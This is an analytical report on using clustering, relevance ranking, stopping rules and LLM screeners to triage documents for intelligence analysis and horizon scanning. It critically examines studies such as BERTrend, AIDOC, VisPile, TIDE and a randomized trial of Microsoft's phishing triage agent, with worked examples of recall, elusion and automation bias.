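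Boutaleb and colleagues tried BERTrend on nearly 185,000 *New York Times* articles from 2019 to early 2023. It produced 10 to 20 weak signals for every two days of news, few enough for a person to read. In January 2020 a topic about the new coronavirus appeared as a weak signal and became a strong one within days. When the researchers added an expert's description, "Diseases, Outbreaks, Illnesses, Viruses", the software picked up an article from 6 January, 12 days earlier than it had without the description but still a week after HealthMap's alert.

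The comparison suggests that a vague idea from a person can be very useful, but it is a single case that the researchers chose knowing how it ended. The same description also matched a November 2019 article about a virus that had closed schools in Colorado, and Boutaleb and colleagues acknowledge that such early matches may be unrelated to the pandemic. They do not count how many other weak signals never developed into anything important. They explain that the field has no agreed test collection and that even experts disagree about what counts as a weak signal.

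*WISDOM* (Ebadi and Auger, 2024), a project of Canada's national research council and its defence research agency, applied similar methods to a defence subject. It combined BERTopic with an analysis of weak signals to look for emerging themes in papers on underwater sensing.

The 2026 study by Zve and colleagues comes closest to a proper forecast. They trained a program to predict, from information available on the day an outlier appeared, whether it would turn out to be a forerunner. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

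F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, a selection with 75% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.67. When trained only on articles older than those it was classifying, the program scored an F1 of 0.76 on the hydrogen articles and 0.80 on a second collection about climate change. Calling every outlier a forerunner would have scored 0.29 and 0.14 respectively. One success was an article of 2 April 2025 about archaeological sites threatened by climate change, which appeared 15 days before the software found a topic on climate and cultural heritage.

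These are good results for a hard problem, though a working system would probably do worse. The evaluation left out articles for which the embedding models gave conflicting results, and a working system would have to classify those too. It would also have to wait for training examples, because it takes time to see whether an outlier has started a topic. The collections were also small, with 42 forerunners in one test and 26 in the other.

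Almost all of the program's success came from where an article lay in relation to existing groups. Without that information, its score on the hydrogen articles in a simpler test fell from 0.91 to 0.39. Forerunners were defined by the same kind of geometry, so the program was predicting what the clustering software would do later. No human reader judged whether the new topics were worth knowing about. Zve and colleagues say that a high score is not evidence that an article is important or even novel, and that nobody should use the method for real decisions without checks by human readers.

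### Dstl's pipeline

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) already uses clustering in its daily work. Its analysts look for new science and technology that could matter to defence. They used to review up to 800 articles a month, of which about 1% gave them something they could act on.

*Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*, a case study from the Analysis Function, the British government's network of analysts, describes software Dstl built that collects academic and other material from public sources. The software sorts millions of papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics, then searches a network of connections for papers only weakly linked to the rest, which might be new or disruptive. It filters articles by date and by more than 200 key phrases, and LLMs assess documents against a range of criteria. The pipeline now handles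 over 300,000 articles a month, and the analysts' hit rate has risen from 1% to "up to 40%".

The search for weakly linked papers is a sensible answer to the problem of the three reports, because it looks for what ordinary clustering discards. But the key phrases may partly reduce this benefit, since a paper on something really new may use words that nobody has put on the list, just as the lawyers' searches missed the "unfortunate situation".

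The improvement in the hit rate is Dstl's own figure. "Up to" suggests the best result rather than the average, and the earlier 1% came from a different way of working. Even so, a change of that size is probably real, and an analyst who finds something useful in every third or fourth article is using her time better than one who finds it in every hundredth. We can't tell how much of the gain comes from clustering, because the phrases and the LLMs also helped select articles.

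A hit rate measures precision, and the case study gives no figure for recall. Suppose the analysts read 200 articles a month and 80 are useful, a hit rate of 40%. With that same hit rate, the pipeline would find 80% of the useful articles if the 300,000 articles contained 100 useful ones, but only 2% if they contained 4,000.

### Tests with analysts and exercise material

Few researchers have watched intelligence analysts use documents grouped by machine. In *VisPile*, Coscia and Endert (2025) built a tool with help from people in the US intelligence community and had six professional analysts try it for 60 minutes each. The analysts worked with 845 invented news reports about a disappearance on a fictional island. BERTopic assigned each report a topic, such as "kidnapping_missing", and the analysts could drag reports into piles and ask an LLM (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to summarise a pile or answer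 questions about it.

All six analysts began with large piles of documents and split them as they learned more. They were drawn to features that saved them reading, and one remarked on how many "features for not reading documents" the tool had. Coscia and Endert mention only one analyst who used the machine's topics to build piles, so their study is better evidence about the LLM functions than about clustering.

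Every analyst in the study worried about whether to trust the LLM's output. The LLM gave one of them an invented meaning for an acronym. Another could not tell whether a missing fact was absent from the reports or the LLM had overlooked it, a problem similar to the lawyers'. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone reached the right answer. It shows that analysts find such tools attractive, which is a reason to test whether the tools make them more accurate.

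In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy on three sets of invented intelligence reports that are popular for training and competitions. Each set mixes reports relevant to a hidden plot with irrelevant ones added as noise. In two of the sets, Crescent and Atlantic Storm, the relevant reports were on average almost as far from each other as from the irrelevant ones. The researchers tried several clustering methods and reported the best F1 score for each set. They also tested LLMs with added tools for storing and retrieving evidence.

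The last column of the table gives the score for marking every report relevant, calculated from the number of reports of each kind. The calculation assumes that the published scores refer to the relevant reports, as is usual.

| Exercise | Relevant / irrelevant reports | Best clustering | Best LLM system | Marking everything relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescent | 25 / 16 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
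| Atlantic Storm | 65 / 46 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Manpad | 21 / 29 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

On that assumption, clustering did worse in all three exercises than making no selection, and the LLM systems did only a little better. They used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now well out of date, so the table is a poor guide to what current LLMs could do with these reports.

The result for clustering will probably hold for longer, because better embeddings may not remove its cause. One of the sample reports describes a Middle East expert from the Pentagon who disappeared after leaving home for a hardware shop. An embedding can place it near other reports of missing people, but its relevance to the plot depends on whether his name or another detail connects it to a report on a different subject. Similarity of subject is a weak guide when the relevant reports describe different parts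 of a plot, and people hiding a plan have good reason to keep those parts from looking alike.

Newer tests come mostly from academic work. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HiPaper*, gave 14 doctoral students a system that groups research papers under labels written by an LLM. Each student used it for up to 25 minutes on each of two topics, one familiar and one unfamiliar. They rated its help with search and discovery at 5.4 out of 7 for the unfamiliar topic and 4.8 for the familiar one. Their other ratings did not differ significantly between the topics, and with five such comparisons one could easily reach significance by chance. The interviews are consistent with the difference, though. Students described the groups as an overview of a field they did not know. Jia and colleagues chose not to measure the quality of the students' reviews and did not compare the system with an ordinary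 search engine.

### Why a good score or a good label can mislead

Developers often check their groups with an automatic score. A common one, the silhouette score, compares a text's average distance to the rest of its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the score is 0.75, which counts as strong separation. But both distances come from the same embeddings that produced the groups. If the embedding model separates articles by length rather than subject, the groups can score well and still be useless to a reader.

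Something similar may have happened in the 2025 study of outliers. One of the nine models, distilbert-base-uncased, was trained on English text, yet it had a silhouette score of 0.94 on the French articles. A model made for French, which the researchers describe as the best performer, scored 0.67. A model that represents French poorly could well sort the articles into a few crude but widely separated groups, but this is only a guess, since Zve and colleagues do not explore the reason. That score alone is not a sound basis for choosing a model for French documents.

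Coherence scores, another common check, measure whether the main words of a topic tend to occur together. Boutaleb and colleagues chose not to use them because a readable topic can be of no interest as a signal. Human readers also group documents for a purpose, which no score measures. An analyst investigating sanctions would group together the sale of a ship, an insurance letter and a change of company director, even though that group would score badly on any measure of similarity.

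Labels create a different problem, because they can hide a group's smaller topics. Suppose a group contains 37 reports about insolvent fish farms and our three about the export of used trays. The 20 most frequent words will come almost entirely from the 37. An LLM given only those words may call the group "Aquaculture bankruptcies", which accurately describes most of the reports but leaves out the three about trays.

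When the documents in a group have little in common, a fluent label can be worse than a clumsy one. A list of keywords such as "lease, virus, quota, ferry" looks wrong, so an analyst will probably open the group to see what happened. An LLM can hide that warning sign by finding a phrase broad enough to cover all four, perhaps "Coastal economy and regulation". Giving the LLM some of the documents as well as the keywords should help, if they include those furthest from the centre of the group and not just the most typical.

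Probasco and Schoeberl gave six people with experience of AI in the US Defense Department a selection of groups of research papers, each labelled with a few phrases that software had extracted from the papers. The experts found the phrases "useful only as shorthand" and had to read titles and abstracts to learn what a group was about. A simple check would be to show a reader five reports from a group and one from outside it. If she can't tell which report doesn't belong, the group has no clear subject, whatever its label.

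### Where clustering is useful

Removing repeats is the safest use, because copies of a text have almost the same embedding and a person can quickly confirm that two documents match. VisPile merges repeated facts and keeps a record of every source, but its designers treat the number of documents behind a fact as a rough sign of how trustworthy it is. This risks the false corroboration that misled some of the Ariane analysts.

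Groups also give a quick picture of what a collection covers. Probasco and Schoeberl's experts found a fast-growing body of research on forged images that most of them hardly knew, and thought it could matter for disinformation and clandestine operations. They also noticed that the selection left out large language models, although the report was published in December 2024. This happened because papers take time to publish and because of how the researchers had chosen the groups. The experts could spot the gap only because they knew the field, and those with the widest personal networks found the method least useful.

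Counting works well if the groups stay the same. Probasco and Schoeberl compared each group's recent growth with that of others of similar size and age, so that old, large fields did not automatically rank highest. Regrouping can distort a count. In BERTrend, the main coronavirus topic began to shrink around March 2020, even though coronavirus dominated the news, because the coverage had split into several neighbouring topics. Newer tools such as *BERTilda* (2026) are designed to track these splits and mergers.

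Finally, similarity search is good for finding more of something a person has already recognised. VisPile has a button that adds up to five documents similar to the LLM's latest answer, and one analyst used it to find a fact that he knew was in the collection but that the LLM had not given him. An analyst who has noticed the line about Tasmania can use the same kind of search to look for other sales of used trays, including any the software filed under bankruptcy.

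## Ranking and filtering: what falls below the cut-off

Ranking with human feedback repeats a similarity search after every few decisions the analyst makes, so items similar to those marked relevant move up the queue.

### A queue that changes as the analyst reads

*Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes AIDOC, an open-source program for horizon scanning built and tested at the NIHR Innovation Observatory in Newcastle, a national centre that looks for new medicines and medical technology. The analyst loads a spreadsheet of documents and marks at least three as relevant. The program turns each text into an embedding, picks up to ten of the relevant documents at random, and sorts the unread ones by their cosine similarity to the ones it picked. The analyst labels the documents at the top,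 which usually gives the program more relevant examples, and it sorts the rest again.

Suppose an analyst begins with three reports of oyster herpes outbreaks. The first sort brings up more outbreaks, including one on a farm that had bought used equipment. Once she marks that report as relevant, the next sort may rank a few documents about equipment sales higher. The queue can reach documents unlike the first three this way, but it can also get stuck. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) simulated reviews of this kind in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*. Their early runs often went through long stretches without a relevant document and then found a new group of them. The researchers suspect the ranking had exhausted one cluster of similar documents before it reached the next. An analyst who gave up during such a stretch would miss the whole second cluster.

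Schmidt and colleagues also tried two additions. In the first, every fifth sort uses a classifier trained on the words in all the relevant documents found so far and in up to three times as many rejected ones. In the second, an LLM checks each document once against the scan's criteria and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no, which the program adds to the similarity score. Because similarity here runs from 0 to 1, the LLM's output outweighs it. A document with a similarity of 0.3 and a yes scores 1.3, so it ranks above one with a similarity of 0.9 and a no.

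### TIDE and the analyst's interest scores

AIDOC learns from relevance labels. The Team Information Decision Engine (TIDE), a tool for British military signals intelligence, learns from an analyst's scores for how interesting reports are, which is closer to importance than relevance is. According to a guide from CREST, Britain's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats, the analyst reads and scores some of the reports. TIDE then works out rules that connect the scores to features of the reports, such as the people, places and things they mention, and uses those rules to rank them all.

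A rule might give a report at least 4 out of 5 if it names both a known courier and the main railway station. An analyst can read such a rule and disagree with it, which she can't do with an embedding. TIDE can also combine a whole team's scores. Its designers made it err towards scoring reports too high, because wasting a minute of reading does less harm than missing a warning.

The test used more than 450 invented reports of intercepted radio messages from the five days before a planned terrorist attack. Most of the messages came from civilians or military police. Postgraduate students and several people from Dstl played the analysts. Those using TIDE scored 18% to 22% of the reports themselves, or roughly 80 to 100, compared with 65% for those without it, and finished 59 minutes sooner on average.

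Analysts using TIDE were also somewhat more accurate. Their accuracy, measured against the ratings of the expert who wrote the scenario, ranged from 0.63 to 0.88 across the five risk levels, compared with 0.59 to 0.74 without the tool. It ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 when analysts could also see their colleagues' scores. Each analyst's successive scores were more consistent too. On a scale where 1 means two sets of scores put the reports in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated, agreement rose from 0.55 without the tool to 0.68 with it and about 0.9 with group feedback. Agreement with the expert also rose, from 0.44 to 0.66 with the tool alone, which is stronger evidence of improvement because people can be consistently wrong.

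Labib, Chakhar and colleagues (2022), who designed TIDE, concluded from their trials in *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems* that it made both individuals and teams more effective and efficient. The time saved is large enough to take seriously. It is harder to tell how many dangerous reports the analysts missed, because CREST reports accuracy but not recall. Accuracy counts correct dismissals as well as correct alarms. If 20 of 450 reports concerned the plot, an analyst who dismissed all 450 would be right about 96% of the time.

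### Work saved and elusion

Researchers who test ranking software usually report the work saved at a given recall, most often 95%. They find the point at which the reader would have seen 95% of the relevant documents, and count what is left. Someone reading in random order would expect to reach 95% recall after reading 95% of the pile and could skip the last 5% anyway, so the measure subtracts that share:

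work saved at recall r = share of documents left unread − (1 − r)

Elusion describes the other side of the cut-off. It is the share of discarded documents that were relevant.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 documents are relevant. The software passes 500 documents to the analyst, including 45 of the relevant ones. Precision is 45 out of 500, or 9%, and recall is 45 out of 50, or 90%. The analyst leaves 95% of the documents unread, so the work saved at 90% recall is 95% − 10%, or 85%. Elusion is 5 in 9,500, or about 0.05%.

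Elusion can be very low even when the filter is poor, because it is the number of relevant documents missed divided by the much larger number of documents discarded. If only 25 of the 50 relevant documents had been among the 500 the software passed, recall would have fallen to 50%, but elusion would still have been only about 0.26%.

### Why a clean sample proves little

In practice the analyst doesn't know that five relevant documents are in the discards. The obvious check is to read a random sample of the discards, so she draws 300. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites 89 seconds as the time a person takes to screen one paper. At that speed, 300 documents take more than seven hours, about a day's work.

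Each of the five has a chance of 1 − 300/9,500, or about 97%, of staying out of the sample. The chance that all five stay out is

(1 − 300/9,500)⁵ ≈ 0.85

so about 85% of the time she finds nothing.

If elusion is p, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant documents in a row is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that elusion is below about 1%. But 1% of 9,500 is 95 documents. If the software had missed 95 relevant documents and passed 45, recall would be 45 out of 140, or 32%. Her sample is therefore consistent with recall of 32% as well as 90%.

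A larger sample reduces the uncertainty only slowly. To be 95% confident that recall was at least 90%, she would have to read about 3,700 of the discards and find no relevant documents. The discards contain five, so she would have only about an 8% chance of finding none.

Sampling the discarded documents can reveal large filtering failures. If 5% of the discards were relevant, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 relevant documents, and the analyst would know at once that something was wrong. Sampling works badly when relevant documents are rare, as they usually are in searches for threats.

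### The AIDOC evaluation

Schmidt and colleagues tested AIDOC on 16 collections in which people had already labelled every document. Twelve came from the Observatory's finished scans, each labelled by one analyst, and held between 116 and 1,727 trial records, funding calls, journal articles or news stories. Some of the news came through a companion tool, SCANAR, which has its own ranking rule. The other four collections were much larger and came from environmental toxicology systematic reviews, which try to find all the research on a stated question.

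The researchers simulated an analyst. They revealed five relevant documents to the program, or one where a collection had fewer than 30, and let it sort the rest. They then uncovered the labels of the top documents, let it sort again, and so on. They ran each simulation 15 times from different starting points. These are some of the average results:

| Collection | Documents (relevant) | Work saved at 95% recall, similarity only | Work saved with classifier and LLM | Share read before the last relevant document, with classifier and LLM |
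|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI technologies, trial records | 1,727 (143) | 56% | 76% | 64% |
| Women's health, funding calls | 677 (5) | 56% | 86% | 8% |
| Health screening, news | 261 (57) | 35% | 49% | 66% |
| Second rapid biomedical scan, journal articles | 352 (53) | 35% | 22% | 88% |
| Quantum technologies, news | 1,262 (254) | 0.3% | 29% | 95% |
| Repurposed medicines, trial records | 280 (74) | 7% | 3% | 97% |
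| Fluoride, systematic review | 4,479 (51) | 89% | 90% | 15% |
| Average of all 16 | | 42% | 50% | 64% |

The paper's headline figure is a theoretical saving of around 65%, which is higher than either average. The paper also reports the share of irrelevant documents that the reader avoids, a normalised measure that makes it easier to compare collections with different proportions of relevant documents. This share averages 60% with the LLM and is close to 65% when the repurposed medicines are excluded, so the headline figure is probably based on it.

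The average also hides that the LLM saved less work on scans than on systematic reviews, with a mean of 39% for the twelve scans and 82% for the four reviews. Most of the scans had a larger share of relevant documents, which limits how much reading anyone could skip, but the gap remains on the normalised measure, at 51% for scans and 88% for reviews.

The ranking did especially badly on two scans. For the repurposed medicines, the Observatory's analysts had needed a second database to decide what was relevant. The titles did not contain enough information, and the ranking was no better than a random order. The quantum scan included long news articles about technology that nobody had yet applied in healthcare. When the researchers stopped counting the vaguest and most distant of these as relevant, the number of relevant articles fell from 254 to 168 and the saving rose from 29% to 50%. Schmidt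 and colleagues think the analysts included too much, so some of those labels may have been wrong. But many scans exist to find weak signals like these, which caused most of the ranking's errors here.

### From 65% to 20%

All these savings assume that the analyst stops at exactly the right moment. Schmidt and colleagues also tested CMH, a rule for stopping once the labels seen so far indicate that recall has probably reached 95%. With CMH, the analyst could have skipped an average of 20% of the documents with the LLM and 17% without it.

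Part of the fall from 65% to 20% comes from comparing two different measures. The 20% is the share of documents left unread. On that measure, stopping at the perfect moment would have left about 55% unread, which is the 50% average plus the 5% that the work-saved formula subtracts. The like-for-like fall is from about 55% to 20%, so most of the saving is still lost.

The rest of the gap arises because an analyst in the middle of a scan doesn't know how many relevant documents exist. The researchers could find the perfect moment to stop because they had labels for every document. In *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) warn that savings calculated from old reviews can't be relied on in new ones.

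CMH tests the hypothesis that the reader has missed the target, and she stops only when her results would be very unlikely if that were true. The test treats the documents she reads as a random sample of those remaining. This is cautious, because a working ranking puts relevant documents nearer the top than chance would.

Suppose the ranking of the same 10,000 documents is so good that the analyst has found all 50 relevant ones after reading 700. If there were three more relevant documents among those she hasn't read, her recall would be 50 out of 53, or 94%, just below the target. To have less than a 5% chance of missing all three, she must read about 63% of the remaining 9,300, which is nearly 5,900 documents, all irrelevant. She stops after about 6,600 and saves 34% of the reading, although she could have stopped before 700 and saved 93%.

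How much she has to read depends heavily on how many relevant documents there are. If she had found 500 instead of 50, she could miss 26 and still meet the target, so reading about a tenth of the remainder would be enough. With only five relevant documents, a single miss would take her below 95%, so she would have to read 95% of the remainder. The women's health scan also had only five relevant funding calls. The ranking put all of them in the first 8% of the pile, but by this arithmetic the analyst could skip only about 5% of it under CMH.

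Schmidt and colleagues also tried two looser settings of CMH, which raised the average share left unread to 27% and 32%. Some runs then stopped slightly too early, with a true recall of 93% or 94%. An organisation doing a quick scan might well accept that recall, but nobody had validated those settings.

### Other ways to decide when to stop

The alternatives to CMH look worse. Repke and colleagues tested 15 stopping methods on 81 collections, and CMH was the only one that never stopped before reaching its target at any setting. One of CMH's two inventors co-wrote the paper, so an independent test is desirable. CMH also stopped later than it needed to. With a recall target of 95%, it reached almost 100% on average, and readers went through about a third of the documents they could have skipped.

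A common rule is to stop after a long run of irrelevant documents. Across the settings that Repke and colleagues tried, such rules reached an average recall of only about 35%, perhaps because they so often stopped at a gap between clusters of relevant documents. Callaghan and colleagues cite an evaluation of stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row, in which recall could be as low as 53% in the worst twentieth of runs. The most common saving in reading was zero.

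Repke and colleagues did not test combined rules such as the SAFE procedure. According to *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening*, that procedure lets reviewers stop only after they have screened a minimum share of the documents and seen a run of irrelevant ones, which should at least keep them from stopping very early.

Reviewers can also check the software's scores for the unread documents. Guidance for EPPI Reviewer, a program for managing reviews, gives an example in which 8,986 items remain and the highest-scoring has a probable relevance of 25.7%. A low top score may not justify stopping, because a classifier's score may reflect only how closely a document resembles those already seen. In the tests by Repke and colleagues, a rule that estimated recall from such scores missed a 95% target in 91% of simulations. The developers of EPPI Reviewer still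 aim to offer an automatic stopping point, but say they must do so with caution.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose stopping when the documents contain enough information to make a decision, instead of when a recall target is met. On reviews of medical tests, this greatly reduced the reading, and in most cases the conclusions remained consistent with all the available evidence. This method suits an analyst who has to answer one question and doesn't need every relevant document. But an answer can seem complete before the evidence against it turns up. The Ariane analysts used an informal version of this rule, and some of them reached the wrong answer.

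### LLMs as screeners

An LLM can also screen documents without the cycle of labelling and sorting. It receives the criteria with each title and abstract and decides whether the document passes. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from systematic reviews, and the results vary widely.

Some language models are very good at screening studies for systematic reviews. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports that Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies in five reviews and cut the reading by 62% to 97%. A third model, Qwen 2.5, found 77% to 89%. Two of the five reviews had only 20 and 24 eligible studies, so missing one more study in either would lower recall by four or five percentage points. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*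 found that small models could reach perfect recall on the reviews it examined, though they also let through many irrelevant papers.

Others are much weaker. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), an LLM screened papers about seven pathogens with 79% precision and 72% recall. For Marburg virus, recall was 64%, so the LLM rejected more than a third of the relevant papers.

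Prompt wording also affects the results. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts with open models. Recall averaged 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The prompts with the best F1 scores had a recall of only 72.2%, because F1 gives precision the same weight as recall. A team that chose its prompt by F1 would lose more than a quarter of the relevant papers.

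Newer models have not yet solved the problem. Huotala and colleagues compared eight new LLMs with seven older ones on reviews in software engineering. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the newer models averaged 0.365, only slightly above the older models' 0.347. Performance varied more between reviews than between models, so an LLM's good result on someone else's question is weak evidence of how it will do on a new one.

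Vague questions cause part of the problem. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues examined cases where LLMs and people disagreed in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026). Recurring causes included key terms with unclear boundaries, too much weight on particular keywords, and wrong guesses about a paper's topic. A better model might make fewer wrong guesses, but it can't determine what "equipment" covers if the person who wrote the requirement never decided.

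*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) is probably the comparison closest to intelligence work. The review was about the social meaning of gaze, and screeners had to interpret what each paper was about, because a paper could mention eye tracking and be irrelevant, or be relevant without using the expected words. An experienced reviewer, a team of four trained assistants and several LLMs screened the same 1,131 records.

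The reviewer, the team and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found 82% to 83% of the 316 papers that the researchers confirmed as eligible, and each let through 42% to 45% of the records. Gemini 3.1 found slightly more of the eligible papers, 83.9%, but let through 56.7% of the records. Both models found fewer eligible papers when they received all the records at once instead of in batches. On this evidence, GPT-5.4 screened about as well as a trained person. Because the reviewer and the team also missed eligible papers, an organisation would be wrong to insist on human screening on the grounds that people miss nothing.

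The two GPT-5.4 runs used the same instructions and records but disagreed on 94 records, 29 of them eligible. Their recall was almost identical, even though they missed partly different papers. Keeping any record that either run keeps would recover those 29 but would mean more reading.

The true recall of all these screeners is probably lower. The researchers could confirm eligibility only for papers they selected for full reading and could obtain. They did not select 209 of the records and could not obtain another 63. Before the comparison began, one person had also removed 4,160 records by title alone, and the researchers did not check how many of those were relevant.

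### Lawsuits, reviews and scans

Lawyers use similar ranking software to find documents for lawsuits, a practice called technology-assisted review, and they seem to accept a lower standard. Repke and colleagues report that a recall target of 70% or less appears to be good enough in legal work. That is slightly below the 75% that the lawyers in Blair and Maron's 1985 study demanded, though well above the 20% they got. In the example with 50 relevant documents, a 70% target would let the software miss 15. Stopping methods designed for such targets don't carry over to systematic reviews, according to Repke and colleagues, and would suit a search for warnings even less.

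Lawsuits and systematic reviews have a fixed question, which many scans lack. Reviewers write down what counts as relevant, and each relevant document they find helps the software to find others. The good results should carry over fairly well to issue-centred scanning, but horizon scans are often, as Schmidt and colleagues put it, "searching beyond the known domain". The first document about exported trays may resemble nothing that anyone has marked as relevant, so the feedback may not move it up the ranking.

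Tests on finished scans can't reveal this failure, because the labels record what an analyst recognised at the time. If she marked the auction notice as irrelevant, a program that ranked it last would be scored as correct. High recall then means that the software's choices match hers, including her mistakes.

Stopping rules also depend on knowing how many documents there are. An analyst who receives hundreds of messages a day never reaches the end of them, and she can't use a rule that requires reading another 5,900 irrelevant documents.

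The comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect. Several reports often contain the same news, so an analyst who sees 70% of the relevant documents may still learn nearly everything in the full set. This overlap doesn't help when only one document contains the warning.

The Observatory has not settled on one method. *Building Automation and AI into Horizon Scanning at the NIHR Innovation Observatory* (O'Keefe, 2026), a presentation of its current tools, describes a program that keeps re-ranking records until they meet a threshold. The Observatory uses this program only for clinical trials, whose records suit it because they follow a standard format. Another tool, RevU, uses generative AI to screen trial records and published papers automatically, and staff can override its decisions. But they can correct a wrong exclusion only if they look at it, and with thousands of exclusions they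 would face the same difficulty as the analyst with her sample of 300.

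## How a machine-ordered queue changes the analyst's judgement

An analyst who is free to overrule a triage tool often sees its ordering, and sometimes its verdict, before she forms her own view. Most of the direct evidence on how this affects her judgement comes from cybersecurity, where analysts sort large numbers of alerts and someone can usually find out later which were real.

### The phishing trial

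Phishing emails impersonate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Staff at a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft's Security Copilot Phishing Triage Agent examines each report, labels it malicious or not malicious, and writes a short explanation. In normal use it also closes the reports it labels not malicious, so analysts never read them.

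Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company, randomly assigned to three groups. The 52 analysts in the Control group received emails in random order. The 56 in the Aware group received the emails labelled malicious before the rest, and saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email. The 59 in the Blind group received emails in the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts and no mention of AI.

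Each analyst classified 25 emails from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted mistakes to see how people would respond. Every queue contained one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict and one malicious email with a false all-clear, whose explanation was adapted from that of a similar harmless email. The other 23 emails, four malicious and 19 harmless, kept their correct verdicts. In the two ordered groups, the five emails labelled malicious came first and the 20 cleared ones followed. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its all-clears were correct, which matched the queue exactly.

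The headline result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group, was calculated rather than observed in the trial. All three groups went through all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated how the Aware group would have done if its members had read only the emails labelled malicious. The calculation assumes that 12% of reported emails are malicious and that the agent makes no mistakes. If 20% are malicious and the agent has 80% precision and recall, the figure falls to 3.1.

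Most of the gain comes from reading fewer emails. If 12 emails in 100 are malicious and the agent picks out exactly those, the analyst reads 12 instead of 100. Bono attributes about 83% of the gain to removing the cleared emails, and the rest to the verdicts and explanations. Over the full queue, the Aware group took about 50 minutes and the Control group 57, a difference that could easily be chance. But the Aware group spent longer on each malicious email, 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. (The paper gives the times per email in seconds, but they add up to the totals for the full queue only if they are minutes.)

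The accuracy results also assume that analysts with the agent read only what it flags.

| | Control group | With a perfect agent | With an agent at 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

With the imperfect agent, Bono found no statistically significant difference in recall and concluded that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. The trial was too small to support that conclusion. He had set out to test whether recall would stay within a narrow margin of that achieved by manual work, such as three percentage points. Recall fell by nine points, or by four after he adjusted for the analysts' experience, and his p-value of 0.497 is compatible with a loss of roughly 15 points.

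### Two readings of the missed threats

Bono also compared how the Aware and Control groups classified each kind of email when they read the whole queue.

| Type of email | Outcome measured | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Analyst called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Analyst called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Analyst called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
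| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Analyst called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first and third rows are not significant, and Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts uncritically. That may be right, but each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the data could also fit an increase of about 25 percentage points in wrongly accepted alarms. The difference in the last row is much clearer. Analysts who saw a false all-clear missed nearly half of the threats, while those who saw no verdict missed about one in six.

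Bono takes this as support for closing the cleared emails without human review. He argues that analysts tend to agree with the agent about them anyway, so the review takes time and adds little protection. But the same figures could also justify keeping the review and hiding the agent's verdict from analysts. The Control group caught 83% of these threats, so people could recognise most of them when no all-clear was attached.

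Of 100 cleared emails, five would be malicious, as the 95% figure implies. Without a review, all five get through. Analysts who see the verdicts would find 2.7 of the five on average, wrongly flag 13 harmless emails and take about three hours. Analysts who did as well as the Control group would find 4.2, wrongly flag 33 and take four hours. Even the kind of review that Bono would drop finds more than half of the missed threats, which is hard to reconcile with his view that it has little benefit. With the verdict hidden, analysts would find about 1.5 more threats but raise 20 more false alarms, or nearly 14 for each extra threat. A security team might well accept the extra false alarms, since one stolen password can do far more damage than 14 wasted investigations, but a team with no spare hours might not.

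We don't know whether hiding the verdict would return reviewers to the Control group's level of performance. One in five of that group's emails was malicious, but only one in twenty cleared emails would be, so a reviewer might become less watchful. The Blind group worked under those conditions from its sixth email onwards, so its miss rate would largely answer the question. Bono uses the group to break down the productivity gain but does not report its miss rate in the results or the appendix.

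The planted mistakes were also artificial, made by swapping the verdict on emails the agent had classified correctly. Emails that really deceive the agent may be harder for people too, in which case both groups would miss more. Finally, Microsoft was testing its own product, and the 80% accuracy was based on its internal measurements. The paper does report the result least favourable to the product, but an independent trial would be more convincing.

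### Automation bias, rare targets and reduced effort

The extra misses could have at least three causes. Analysts may have accepted the all-clear despite evidence against it, which is automation bias. They may have stopped expecting threats because so few remained, or they may have looked less carefully. Other experiments have studied each of these causes.

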